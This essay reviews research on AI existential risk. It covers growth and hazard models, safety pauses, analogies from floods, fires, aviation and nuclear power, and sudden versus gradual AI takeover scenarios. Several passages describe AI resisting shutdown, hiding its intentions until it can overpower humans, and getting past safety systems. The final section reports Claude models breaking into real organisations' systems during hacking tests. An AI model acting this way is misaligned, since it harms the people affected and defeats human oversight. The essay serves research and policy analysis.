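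But defenders may not fix every flaw they find. If they repaired only 80 per cent, attackers could still use about 21 flaws in the last row of the table instead of one. Hospitals that cannot take their computers offline to install updates might benefit little. The table also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although companies keep releasing new software.

### A less likely catastrophe or a smaller one?

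Protection does not reduce the size of a catastrophe in any of these models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner lowers the yearly chance of extinction, and the defenders in the software example reduce the number of openings for an attack but not the damage an attack does. The models are therefore more relevant to whether failure is certain than to the Getting Worse premise.

These models have limited bearing even on that question. If the hazard falls fast enough, humanity may never suffer an existential catastrophe. But a society could avoid extinction forever and still have several failures that pass Cappelen and colleagues' threshold of 10,000 deaths.

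Using the hazard equation to model the size of failures requires a new assumption, because measures that prevent failures need not make the remaining ones less harmful. A better lock on a laboratory door, for example, does not make an escaped virus any less deadly. With that assumption, we could let δ stand for the expected deaths in a failure. After the turning point, more power would then mean less harmful failures, and Getting Worse would be false.

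Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that getting richer does not make people willing to pay a larger share of their income to prevent a catastrophe that only cuts everyone's consumption by some percentage. For example, someone with a γ of 2 would give up about 2.4 per cent of their income to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing a fifth of it, whether they were rich or poor. But people will pay a larger share to prevent a disaster that kills as they get richer, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. This is a reason to expect growth to improve protection against deadly disasters more than against purely economic ones.

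### More than one planner

The planner in these models weighs the costs and benefits for everyone and acts on the result. Real governments seem to fall far short of this. Shulman and Thornley estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 to 1.75 per cent or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this spending is only about 0.06 per cent of world consumption. If the estimate is even roughly right, governments are passing up cheap protection that such a planner would already have bought.

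Rivalry makes the problem worse. In a 2019 discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. This is a strong objection because the models rely on sacrifices getting easier with wealth. Wealth does make it easier to give up consumption, but it may not make it easier to give up military security, because doing so risks people's lives and freedom, which wealth makes more valuable.

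*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) replaces the planner with competing teams. If racing makes the teams richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner eventually starts paying for safety. But the outcome is often worse than a single planner would choose. It improves when the teams trust each other or when one has a large enough lead to be careful.

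Danger can also discourage people from protecting themselves. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more, since they may not be there to enjoy it. If people discount the future by 2 per cent a year, a safety project whose benefits would arrive in 50 years is worth about 37 per cent of its full value today. Adding a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction reduces this to less than 14 per cent. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model already allows for this effect and still eventually spends on safety, so the effect need not prevent the hazard from falling.

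In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh suggests that modern economies may be systematically better at creating dangerous capabilities than at building safeguards. If so, speeding up the whole economy would not speed up both equally.

### Time to build the safeguards

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their conclusion about faster growth can fail if safeguards don't improve faster when technology does. Suppose the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, while laws and safety tools reduce it by a factor proportional to the square of time. With suitable starting values, humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows with time to the power of 1.5, but laws and tools improve at the same rate as before, that chance falls to zero.

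AI may leave very little time for protective measures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone notices the danger, people may never take the measures that the growth models predict. The hazard in those models starts to fall after decades, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task. The AI Futures Project, whose judgments Gan uses, puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI in that period at 75 per cent. Other forecasters give much lower figures.

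Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the risk below about 5 per cent a month while delaying AI by no more than a year. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company put all its computing power into safety research, so the work would take 17.2 of the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both limits.

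In the scenario, giving safety researchers 20 times their usual share of computing power makes them learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

Gan prefers to spend the first year entirely on safety research, then develop AI at the original pace and use all the remaining computing power for safety. The plan works if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose about 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

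Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning about stagnation does not count against such a plan, because the pause is temporary and safety research continues during it. Pausing early also adds little risk, since the first systems are much less dangerous than later ones. The plan assumes that what researchers learn from weaker systems will still protect people from stronger ones, a point on which Yudkowsky and Barak disagreed. The estimate of the research's productivity is inferred from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

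## What floods, fires, aircraft and reactors show about protection

Storms, floods, fires, air crashes and reactor accidents have much longer records than AI, and people have built defences against them for decades. Some of these defences improved faster than the danger grew. Others stopped the frequent small failures but left rarer, larger ones.

None of these cases tests the Getting Worse premise exactly, because power means something different in each. Building shelters does not make cyclones stronger, though more people and buildings may be in their path. Aircraft and reactors are closer to AI, because people build the thing that fails.

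| Case | What stands for power | Safeguard | How often failures happen | How large they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclones in Bangladesh | Strength of the storm, people on the coast | Warnings and shelters | Safeguards have no effect on this | Far fewer deaths per severe storm |
| Airliners | Number of people one aircraft carries | Better equipment, training and checks | Much less often per passenger | Larger aircraft can kill more people at once |
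| Levees | What people build on the flood plain | The levee | Less often | Larger when the levee fails |
| Forest fires | Fuel and dry weather | Putting fires out | Fewer fires escape | Those that escape burn more severely |
| Nuclear reactors | Number and output of reactors | Reforms after accidents | Less often per reactor | Typical accident cheaper, worst ones very costly |

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

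*Bay of Bengal’s October cyclones grow ‘less frequent, more intense’* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives official death tolls for several severe storms. *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* and *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters* (Alam, 2026) give the storms' categories, which run from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest).

| Year | Category | Deaths in Bangladesh |
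|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3 | about 300,000 |
| 1991 | 5 | over 138,000 |
| 2007 | 4 | 3,363 |
| 2013 to 2017 (four storms) | 1 | 6 to 45 each |

The low tolls in the bottom row prove little, because those storms were weak. But the 1991 cyclone was stronger than the one in 1970 and killed less than half as many people, and the 2007 cyclone killed about a fortieth as many as the 1991 one, though it was only one category weaker. Protection may not explain the whole difference, because the storms hit different stretches of coast. However, the country's population had roughly doubled since 1970, which on its own would have pushed the tolls up.

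Protection took a long time to work. After storms in 1960 and 1961 killed about 20,000 people, the government built 132 two-storey offices with upper floors for use as shelters. These were far too few in 1970. Two years later, the government and the Red Crescent Society founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which brings forecasts, first aid and rescue to coastal villages. In 1991 the warnings reached people, but many stayed at home because they distrusted the warnings, feared robbery or had no shelter nearby. Alam finds that many older residents still prefer their own homes or a neighbour's sturdier house to a public shelter.

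A cyclone shelter reduces the harm a storm does to people without making the next storm stronger, so the argument that protection can lead to a worse catastrophe does not apply to it. Shelters could in principle encourage people to stay on a dangerous coast, but everyone who reaches one is still much safer than they would be outside.

The protection is also narrow, because a system that moves people out of the way in advance does much less against lightning and landslides, which can strike with little warning. In *Lightning, landslides and extreme rainfall test Bangladesh’s disaster preparedness* (2026), Chowdhury reports that rain, landslides and floods killed at least 44 people in July 2026, and that lightning killed 14 in one day in April.

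### Are richer countries safer?

Most people who die in cyclones live in poorer countries. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* puts the worldwide toll at about 412,000 between 1980 and 2009. Average deaths per storm fell from decade to decade, but the number of storms and total deaths both rose.

Averages are a poor guide here, because fewer than 2 per cent of the storms killed more than 1,000 people, and two storms caused over two-thirds of all the deaths. Those two were the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh and Cyclone Nargis, which hit Myanmar in 2008. On these figures, Nargis must have killed at least 135,000 people, about forty times as many as the cyclone that struck neighbouring Bangladesh six months earlier.

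Both countries were poor, so income cannot explain much of that gap. The storms and coastlines differed, but so did the preparations. In the economic models of growth and risk, people start paying for safety once they are rich enough. Bangladesh started well before it reached that point, probably because warnings and concrete shelters are cheap for the number of lives they save.

### Air travel

The management scientist Arnold Barnett and his former student Jan Reig Torra measured air safety by passenger boardings per death. Fortune (2025) gives their figures for the earliest period and the two latest, and MIT News gives the figures for the decades in between.

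| Period | Boardings per death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade and is now about 39 times lower than in the first period. The pace has not slowed, which is some evidence against the idea that each improvement in safety is harder than the one before. But the later halvings may have taken far more work, which these figures do not measure.

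They also do not measure the size of crashes, which may have grown if, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest, maintenance checklists led to larger aircraft. Suppose an airline replaces aircraft that carry 100 people with ones that carry 300, while the risk per boarding falls 39-fold. A crash that kills everyone aboard now kills three times as many people, but expected deaths per flight are 13 times lower. Someone who looked only at deaths per crash would think the safety measures had made things worse.

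Cappelen and colleagues think their argument would be stronger if transport were moving towards vehicles that carried millions of people at once. But if boarding such a vehicle were no riskier than boarding today's aircraft, it would cause no more expected deaths per passenger. Anyone who found it more troubling would need another reason, such as catastrophe aversion or the harm to a society that lost a million people in a day.

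An air crash kills the people aboard and perhaps some on the ground, but it does not spread to other aircraft. Investigators can find the cause, and airlines can fix the same fault in every other plane of that type. If the first crash killed millions, all of them would die before airlines could learn from it.

### Levees and the people behind them

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off its flood plain. It stops ordinary floods completely, so the land behind it looks safe and people build on it. When a flood gets over or through the levee, it reaches more homes, and the people in them may be less prepared. Researchers call the extra building the levee effect.

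Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimated that new levees in the United States raised the rate of house building by more than 50 per cent compared with areas without levees. The effect faded but lasted for decades. Ding, Lin and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the country in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*. They combined records of thousands of levees with about 70 years of land-use data, as they explain in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*. After a levee was built, towns spread faster on the land behind it than in the surrounding county.

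A larger flood does not necessarily mean the levee was a mistake. Suppose a flood plain has 1,000 homes, builders add 20 a year, and the river floods them all once a decade on average. A levee reduces floods to one a century on average but leads builders to add 30 homes a year.

| After 30 years | Without the levee | With the levee |
|---|---|---|
| Homes on the flood plain | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Chance of a flood each year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
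| Homes flooded when one comes | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Average homes flooded per year | 160 | 19 |

When a flood does come, it is about a fifth larger, but the average yearly damage is much lower. The benefit would disappear only if the levee attracted enough building to bring the flood plain to 16,000 homes, or if each flooded home suffered far more damage than before. The second could happen, because only an unusually high river gets over a levee, and people who feel safe may not have moved their belongings upstairs or bought insurance.

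Both studies show that levees increase how much a flood could destroy, but neither measured flood damage, so they don't settle whether levees increase the expected loss. Ding and colleagues also found that laws and regulations in the United States seem to have gradually reversed the effect. A government can build a levee and also restrict development behind it.

In Bangladesh, too, embankments may have made some flood-prone areas look safer than they are and so exposed a larger share of the population, according to LSE's *Tackling flooding in Bangladesh in a changing climate*. More recent policies discourage settlement in the most dangerous places and supply water-resistant building materials.

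### Putting out every fire

Firefighters can put out most forest fires quickly because most start in mild weather and burn gently. The fires that escape usually burn in hot, dry and windy conditions. The fire ecologist Mark Kreider writes in The Invading Sea that about 2 per cent of fires escape, and that these account for about 98 per cent of the area burned in a typical year.

Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, distinguish two ways fire suppression can make fires worse. In the "suppression paradox", putting out a fire today leaves more fuel for a later one. In the "suppression bias", firefighters put out the mild fires, so the remaining ones are more severe on average, even if the amount of fuel has not changed.

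Almost all forests have some firefighting, so the researchers could not compare places with and without it. Instead, they simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only the effort to put them out. Under the most aggressive policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than twice as large as with no suppression. Average severity rose by as much as about a century of climate change would raise it in their model. The largest 1 per cent of fires made up 91 per cent of the burned area under this policy, compared with 4 per cent without suppression.

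Even so, suppression reduced the total area burned. The total matters because stopping small failures raises the average size of those that remain, even when it reduces the total damage. Suppose nine fires would each destroy one house and a tenth fire, in a gale, would destroy 91, for an average of 10 houses per fire. If firefighters put out the nine small fires in time, nine houses are saved, but the average for the fires that escape rises to 91.

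The build-up of fuel is more worrying. If the brush that those nine fires would have burned made the tenth destroy more than 100 houses, it would have been better to let them all burn. This case fits the climber argument best, because preventing early failures makes a later one more powerful. But foresters can burn off fuel on purpose in mild weather, which removes the danger without waiting for an accident.

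Kreider and colleagues also simulated a policy of fighting intense fires harder than gentle ones, as far as firefighters can. Fires under this policy were usually a little less severe than with no suppression. The burned area also grew more slowly as the climate became drier, doubling every 44 years, compared with 39 with no suppression and 14 under the most aggressive policy. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests*, a separate simulation study, similarly found that fighting fires less in mild years created more opportunities to stop them in bad ones.

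These results come from models, and a real fire service has to worry that a mild fire will become dangerous when the wind changes. In the University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024), Higuera advises accepting more fires "when safely possible", which it often won't be near a town.

### Nuclear accidents became rarer, but did they get worse?

For nuclear power, the answer depends on whether we measure how often accidents happen, what a typical one costs or what the worst ones cost. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled data on 174 accidents at reactors and other nuclear sites. They measured each accident's size in dollars, including clean-up, evacuation and lost property, and added $6 million for each death.

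Accidents that cost more than $20 million became much less frequent per reactor from the 1970s on. The rate dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one accident a year across the 388 reactors then running.

The median cost of accidents above $20 million also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Some of this fall may come from better reporting of small accidents after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, rather than from better safety.

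The largest accidents showed the opposite pattern. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a follow-up by Wheatley and colleagues, covers 216 events, and Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 per cent of their total cost. The University of Sussex puts the cost of those two accidents at $425 billion.

Wheatley and colleagues describe accidents since 1980 with a formula in which large losses are surprisingly common. The chance that an accident above $20 million costs at least x times that amount is

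x^−0.55

About 28 per cent of these accidents therefore cost at least ten times the threshold, and about 8 per cent cost at least a hundred times the threshold. With no upper limit on damage, the average cost would be infinite. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the estimated average loss is about $1.5 billion a year. If an accident could cost ten times as much, the estimate rises to about $5.5 billion. Most of the expected harm comes from kinds of accident that have happened once or never, so we can learn little about it from a long run of safe years.

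Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms may have changed the pattern, since better control of a complex system often reduces small failures but makes extreme ones larger or more frequent. But the absence of a disaster as costly as Fukushima before 1980 is only weak evidence that such disasters later became more likely, because the data include just 44 accidents above the threshold from that period. Even if the later formula had applied all along, there would have been about a 73 per cent chance that none of the 44 cost as much as Fukushima.

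Critics raise other objections, several of which Wheatley and colleagues report. Engineers normally estimate nuclear risk by listing the ways a plant could fail and giving each a probability. Specialists in this method say its estimates look too optimistic beside the historical record mainly because many studies leave out events that start outside the plant, such as earthquakes. Others argue that pooling past accidents is misleading, because every reactor is different and operators make changes after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem, since the businesses they cover also learn, yet insurers still find stable patterns in the losses. They concede that their forecasts are very uncertain. In 2015 they gave even odds of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and a year later they changed the period to 60 to 150 years.

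Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted only accidents in which a reactor core melted and estimated one for every 3,704 years of reactor operation. They found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents, depending on which database they used. With so few meltdowns, a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

The choice to measure accidents in dollars also matters. Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Fukushima at $166 billion and cite at least 573 early deaths from the evacuation. Valued at $6 million each, those deaths come to about 2 per cent of the total. An accident can therefore be much larger when measured in dollars than in deaths, the measure used for the other cases here and in most of the argument about AI.

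Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether their argument applies to nuclear safety. It seems not to, because a reactor does not become more powerful the longer it runs without an accident, but they think it might if one accident could trigger others. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, but the same earthquake and tsunami had hit them all, so the meltdowns had a shared cause and were not a chain reaction between plants.

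### Why some safeguards raise the stakes

Levees and cyclone shelters both protect people from water, but levees do more to encourage building on land that could flood. A levee makes the land usable all year, so it attracts houses and factories. A shelter is useful for a few hours during a storm and doesn't protect property, so it gives people little reason to move to the coast. In general, a safeguard increases how much people could lose in a disaster when it removes the everyday signs of danger or makes a risky activity more profitable.

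How a safeguard performs in the worst conditions also matters. Levees and ordinary firefighting work best against mild events and can fail almost completely in extreme ones. In the earlier formula, the share of damage that gets through is close to zero for a small flood and close to one for a flood that breaches the levee. Warnings can still work in the strongest storm, as long as people have somewhere safe to go.

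The levee laws and the fire simulations suggest that people can often correct the problem by adding a second measure, such as limits on building or deliberate burning. For AI, the equivalent might be a rule against putting a system in charge of a power grid merely because it has not failed yet. Such a rule would limit the damage from a failure, while other safeguards made failures rarer.

### Failures that people could learn from

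In nearly all of these cases, protection improved after people had died, and each reform dealt with a weakness that the event had exposed. Bangladesh expanded its shelters after the cyclones of 1970 and 1991. Nuclear engineers adopted the principle of several barriers against radiation after a fire at Windscale in Britain in 1957, and introduced full-scale control-room simulators after Three Mile Island. Since Fukushima, they have worked on cooling reactors for long periods without mains electricity.

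This worked because most of the world was unharmed and could try again. It worked best in aviation, where there were many crashes and each was small compared with the whole industry. Large nuclear accidents have been so rare that researchers still disagree about whether the worst ones are becoming more likely.

The hazards also stayed much the same while people studied them. Cyclones don't adapt to shelters, but a person using AI to attack a hospital can look for weaknesses that earlier repairs missed, and so might a capable AI system with harmful goals. The record therefore supports Barak's hope of learning from smaller failures only if AI failures begin small and the lessons still hold for stronger systems. It includes no example of people learning to prevent a catastrophe that would have killed everyone the first time it happened.

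## Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes compared

People have never lost control of the world to machines, so any comparison of the ways this might happen has to rely on imagined scenarios. In the best-known ones, a single AI far more capable than people escapes their control and quickly defeats them. In more recent ones, many AI systems gradually make society more fragile or make people less important to it, and no AI has to plan a takeover.

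### One blow or many small ones

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the sudden and gradual cases the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or causes its irreversible decline. An accumulative catastrophe starts with smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes permanent collapse.

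Her main example of the decisive kind is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It first takes over computers, which makes it better at taking over everything else. Because modern economies are interconnected, it can then spread to power grids and factories. It treats anyone who might switch it off as an obstacle. Nothing slows it down in the way that starvation slows predators that eat too much of their prey.

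Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario takes place in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made it hard to know what to believe, and household devices have given hackers a way into important networks. Society survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because so few people trust them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

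The causes of this catastrophe go back many years, because a healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout. But most of the deaths would probably come soon after the power failed, so an accumulative catastrophe can be sudden for the people who die in it.

The scenario is least convincing in its claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards. Countries could also use any connections that still worked to help each other.

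### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss that needs no final disaster. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work.
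3. As AI replaces that work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that harm people, and AI may be better at earning those rewards.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when a rich company uses its money to change the law.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

The second step is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, so companies have had good reason to make what workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states living on oil money depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This is some of the best real-world evidence for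 the third step, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to a rival run by faster AI, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its neighbours. Attempts to help can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

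Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute form, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment might kill nobody, so its scale could be zero. AI could also become powerful enough to run the world this way without any event deadly enough to count as a "failure" in the climber argument.

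### What the gradual scenarios leave out

In August 2026 the philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised both accounts for treating society as too passive. In his view, they include the ways in which harmful trends reinforce each other but leave out the ways in which people push back. He names several missing mechanisms:

- **Interpretation:** people act on what they believe about a technology, just as customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.
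- **Mobilisation:** English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023.
- **Lock-in:** early decisions can be hard to undo, as with the width of railway tracks.
- **Divergence:** the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so people may lose influence in one place and keep it in another.
- **Attachment and resentment:** some people may grow close to AI companions, while others rebel against being pushed to use AI.

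Jedlička concludes that a gradual trend could split, reverse or suddenly speed up. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not that AI has arrived. Mass strikes over jobs that AI has not yet taken might be an example.

His criticism is partly right. Kasirzadeh does include riots and wars, but in her scenario they only make the collapse worse. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but they expect AI-run surveillance and police to make it increasingly difficult. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people would resist while companies and governments still needed them. Some of Jedlička's own mechanisms also offer little reassurance, since lock-in would make lost influence harder to regain and the textile workers did not stop the machines.

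This dispute is hard to settle with more scenarios. A scenario can show that a series of believable steps could lead to a catastrophe, and which steps to watch for, but not how likely they are. The 40 per cent job loss in Kasirzadeh's story is not a measured figure, and details like this make a story more vivid but less probable. If a scenario needs five independent trends, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all five happening is only about 17 per cent. This is not an estimate of accumulative risk, because the real trends might make one another more likely and other combinations could also lead to collapse. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test her hypothesis with computer simulations. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, which could at least show whether the process had begun.

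### When the final loss is the same

For a fair comparison, suppose that in thirty years humanity is alive but permanently powerless. In one case, an AI takes control in the last week. In the other, people lose influence steadily over the whole thirty years.

| | Takeover in one week | Decline over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Perhaps none, if the AI hides its intentions | Many signs, but each is easy to explain away |
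| Chances to correct | Almost all come before the takeover starts | Many at first, then fewer |
| Who could respond | The developer and a few governments | Many regulators, companies and voters, with nobody in charge |
| Would people notice? | Probably, once it was under way | Perhaps not while incomes were rising |
| Recovery | Very hard against a stronger AI | Very hard once AI runs the economy and the police |

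People might miss a gradual loss because the usual measures of success would look good. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI can do every job. Workers who judged AI by their pay would have little reason to object until late in the process.

The two cases also call for different responses. For sudden takeovers, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find. Such a network might notice a gradual decline but would probably be far too slow to stop an AI that could take over within a week.

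Having thirty years to reverse a decline helps only if people can still act during that time. If they had a constant 10 per cent chance of reversing it each year, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of doing so within thirty years. If the yearly chance started at 10 per cent but shrank by a fifth every year, the total would be only about 40 per cent, and more time would add almost nothing. The yearly chance might well shrink, because strikes lose their force when AI can do the strikers' jobs, and voters have less control over officials who rely on AI advice that nobody can check.

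Warnings and chances to correct make the gradual loss less likely, but no less bad if it happens anyway, because by then people have missed every chance. Any difference in severity has to come from what people live through. A violent takeover might kill millions, while a gradual decline might be comfortable almost to the end. But people would lose influence much earlier in the gradual case. If the decline were steady, the influence they lost along the way would equal fifteen years of complete powerlessness, whereas people facing a takeover would keep full control until the last week.

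### When no single step looks dangerous

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Vredenburgh compares accumulative AI risk to a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation let banks keep less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small problems did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that one shock could spread through the whole system.

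Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle may not prevent gradual AI catastrophes. The principle is, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose a government sets the limit at 1 per cent, and each of 200 new uses of AI adds an independent 0.05 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each use is well below the limit, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent. The government would permit all 200 if it judged them one at a time, but not if it judged them as a group, and Vredenburgh says the principle does not specify which to do. Sudden catastrophes raise the same problem, because each slightly more capable model may add only a little to the chance of a takeover.

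Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose *AI Survival Stories* she was discussing, reply that the speed of a catastrophe and its outcome vary independently. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors with barely enough to eat, while fairly weak AI systems could drive humanity extinct over hundreds of years. They are right, so we can infer very little about how bad a catastrophe will be from the fact that it is gradual.

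They accept that governments would find it hard to apply the principle to small steps, but think an ideal decision-maker would still ban AI at some point, because they would count the effect of today's decision on later ones. In the example, if approving the first use of AI made it 20 percentage points more likely that the other 199 would go ahead, it would add about 1.9 per cent to the total risk, which is over the limit. They also argue that the accumulated risk must cross the limit eventually, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

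The point about later decisions answers Vredenburgh's puzzle well, because it can make a single step count as dangerous. The point about accumulated risk is weaker, because it assumes that we should add the steps together, and she was asking whether we should. Neither point helps much with her practical worry that politicians who think only a few years ahead will judge each step separately.

Vredenburgh also wants "existential threat" to include a future in which people survive with very low well-being. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that this is likely. They think AIs in control of humanity would have to intend it, and that competition for resources that pushed people down to subsistence would probably push them further, to extinction. The account of gradual disempowerment suggests how people could become poor without anyone intending it, because AI systems kept outbidding them,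 but it offers less reason to expect the process to stop at subsistence.

### Accidents as warnings

Even if foresight is unlikely to persuade people to stop AI development, an accident might. In one scenario in *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI that can destroy a small city. A safety system stops it, so nobody is alarmed and research continues. Some years later, a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have banned the research that led to the second.

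They therefore propose "accident leveraging", which means trying to turn an accident or near-accident into a ban on research into potentially dangerous AI. Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. A ban is also more likely if an AI is clearly to blame and developers cannot simply promise to fix the fault. The historical record is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and governments still allow them.

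Critics took the proposal to mean that safety researchers should let accidents happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that it supports neither causing accidents nor allowing them, where allowing means standing by despite having a duty to help and knowing one could prevent the harm. They say they only want more effort to go into what happens after an accident.

One passage in the original paper makes this denial harder to accept. It suggests that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability laws, which make companies pay for accidents, over laws that require a licence before release, and it acknowledges that liability laws are less likely to prevent accidents. A government might have other good reasons to choose liability. But if it chose liability because more accidents would happen, it would be allowing them in the ordinary sense of the word.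 Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who weakened safety rules in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims as a mere means to protect others.

Accidents are also a poor warning of accumulative risks. Banks survived small shocks for years while the system was becoming more fragile, and a society that relied heavily on AI might do the same. Vredenburgh therefore recommends something like the stress tests that central banks now use to work out how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

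### Would mass unemployment lead to a ban?

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that AI accidents will warn people in time. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch, and a very large one may leave nobody able to respond. An AI might also behave well until it is strong enough to overpower humans. Sterri and Skjelbred expect job losses to be a better warning, because millions of unemployed people are harder to dismiss than a software fault. Unions in many countries could then demand a ban on advanced AI research.

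The plan depends on AI replacing workers quickly. If it happens slowly, some workers will find new jobs, governments will calm others with small concessions, and many will blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, for now, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income. They admit this is ethically dubious but think it better than relying on accidents, because society generally lets companies replace workers with machines. They also warn that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, make war more likely and increase the number of skilled people willing to use AI for mass violence.

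These are serious harms to accept for an uncertain benefit. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne know of no good example of workers' unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field. Unrest has usually only delayed automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also doubt that unrest would spread across borders. If European workers won a ban, the United States and China could keep automating, which would give them an economic advantage.

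Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still worry that rapid automation would make AI harder to remove. A country that had handed its offices and factories over to AI could not easily go back, however angry its workers were. They are unsure whether this would outweigh the extra public support for a ban. The account of gradual disempowerment adds to the worry, because unions have power only while employers need their members. By the time enough people had lost their jobs to form a worldwide movement, a strike might have no effect.

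## What has been observed as AI models grow more capable

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but AI models have failed in smaller ways, and companies and governments now publish some of the details. These failures are evidence of whether more capable models fail more often, more harmfully or differently. Most of the figures from 2026 concern Claude, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic. The most capable Claude models are called Mythos, and the other lines include Opus and Sonnet.

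### Four break-ins during security tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's public versions have.

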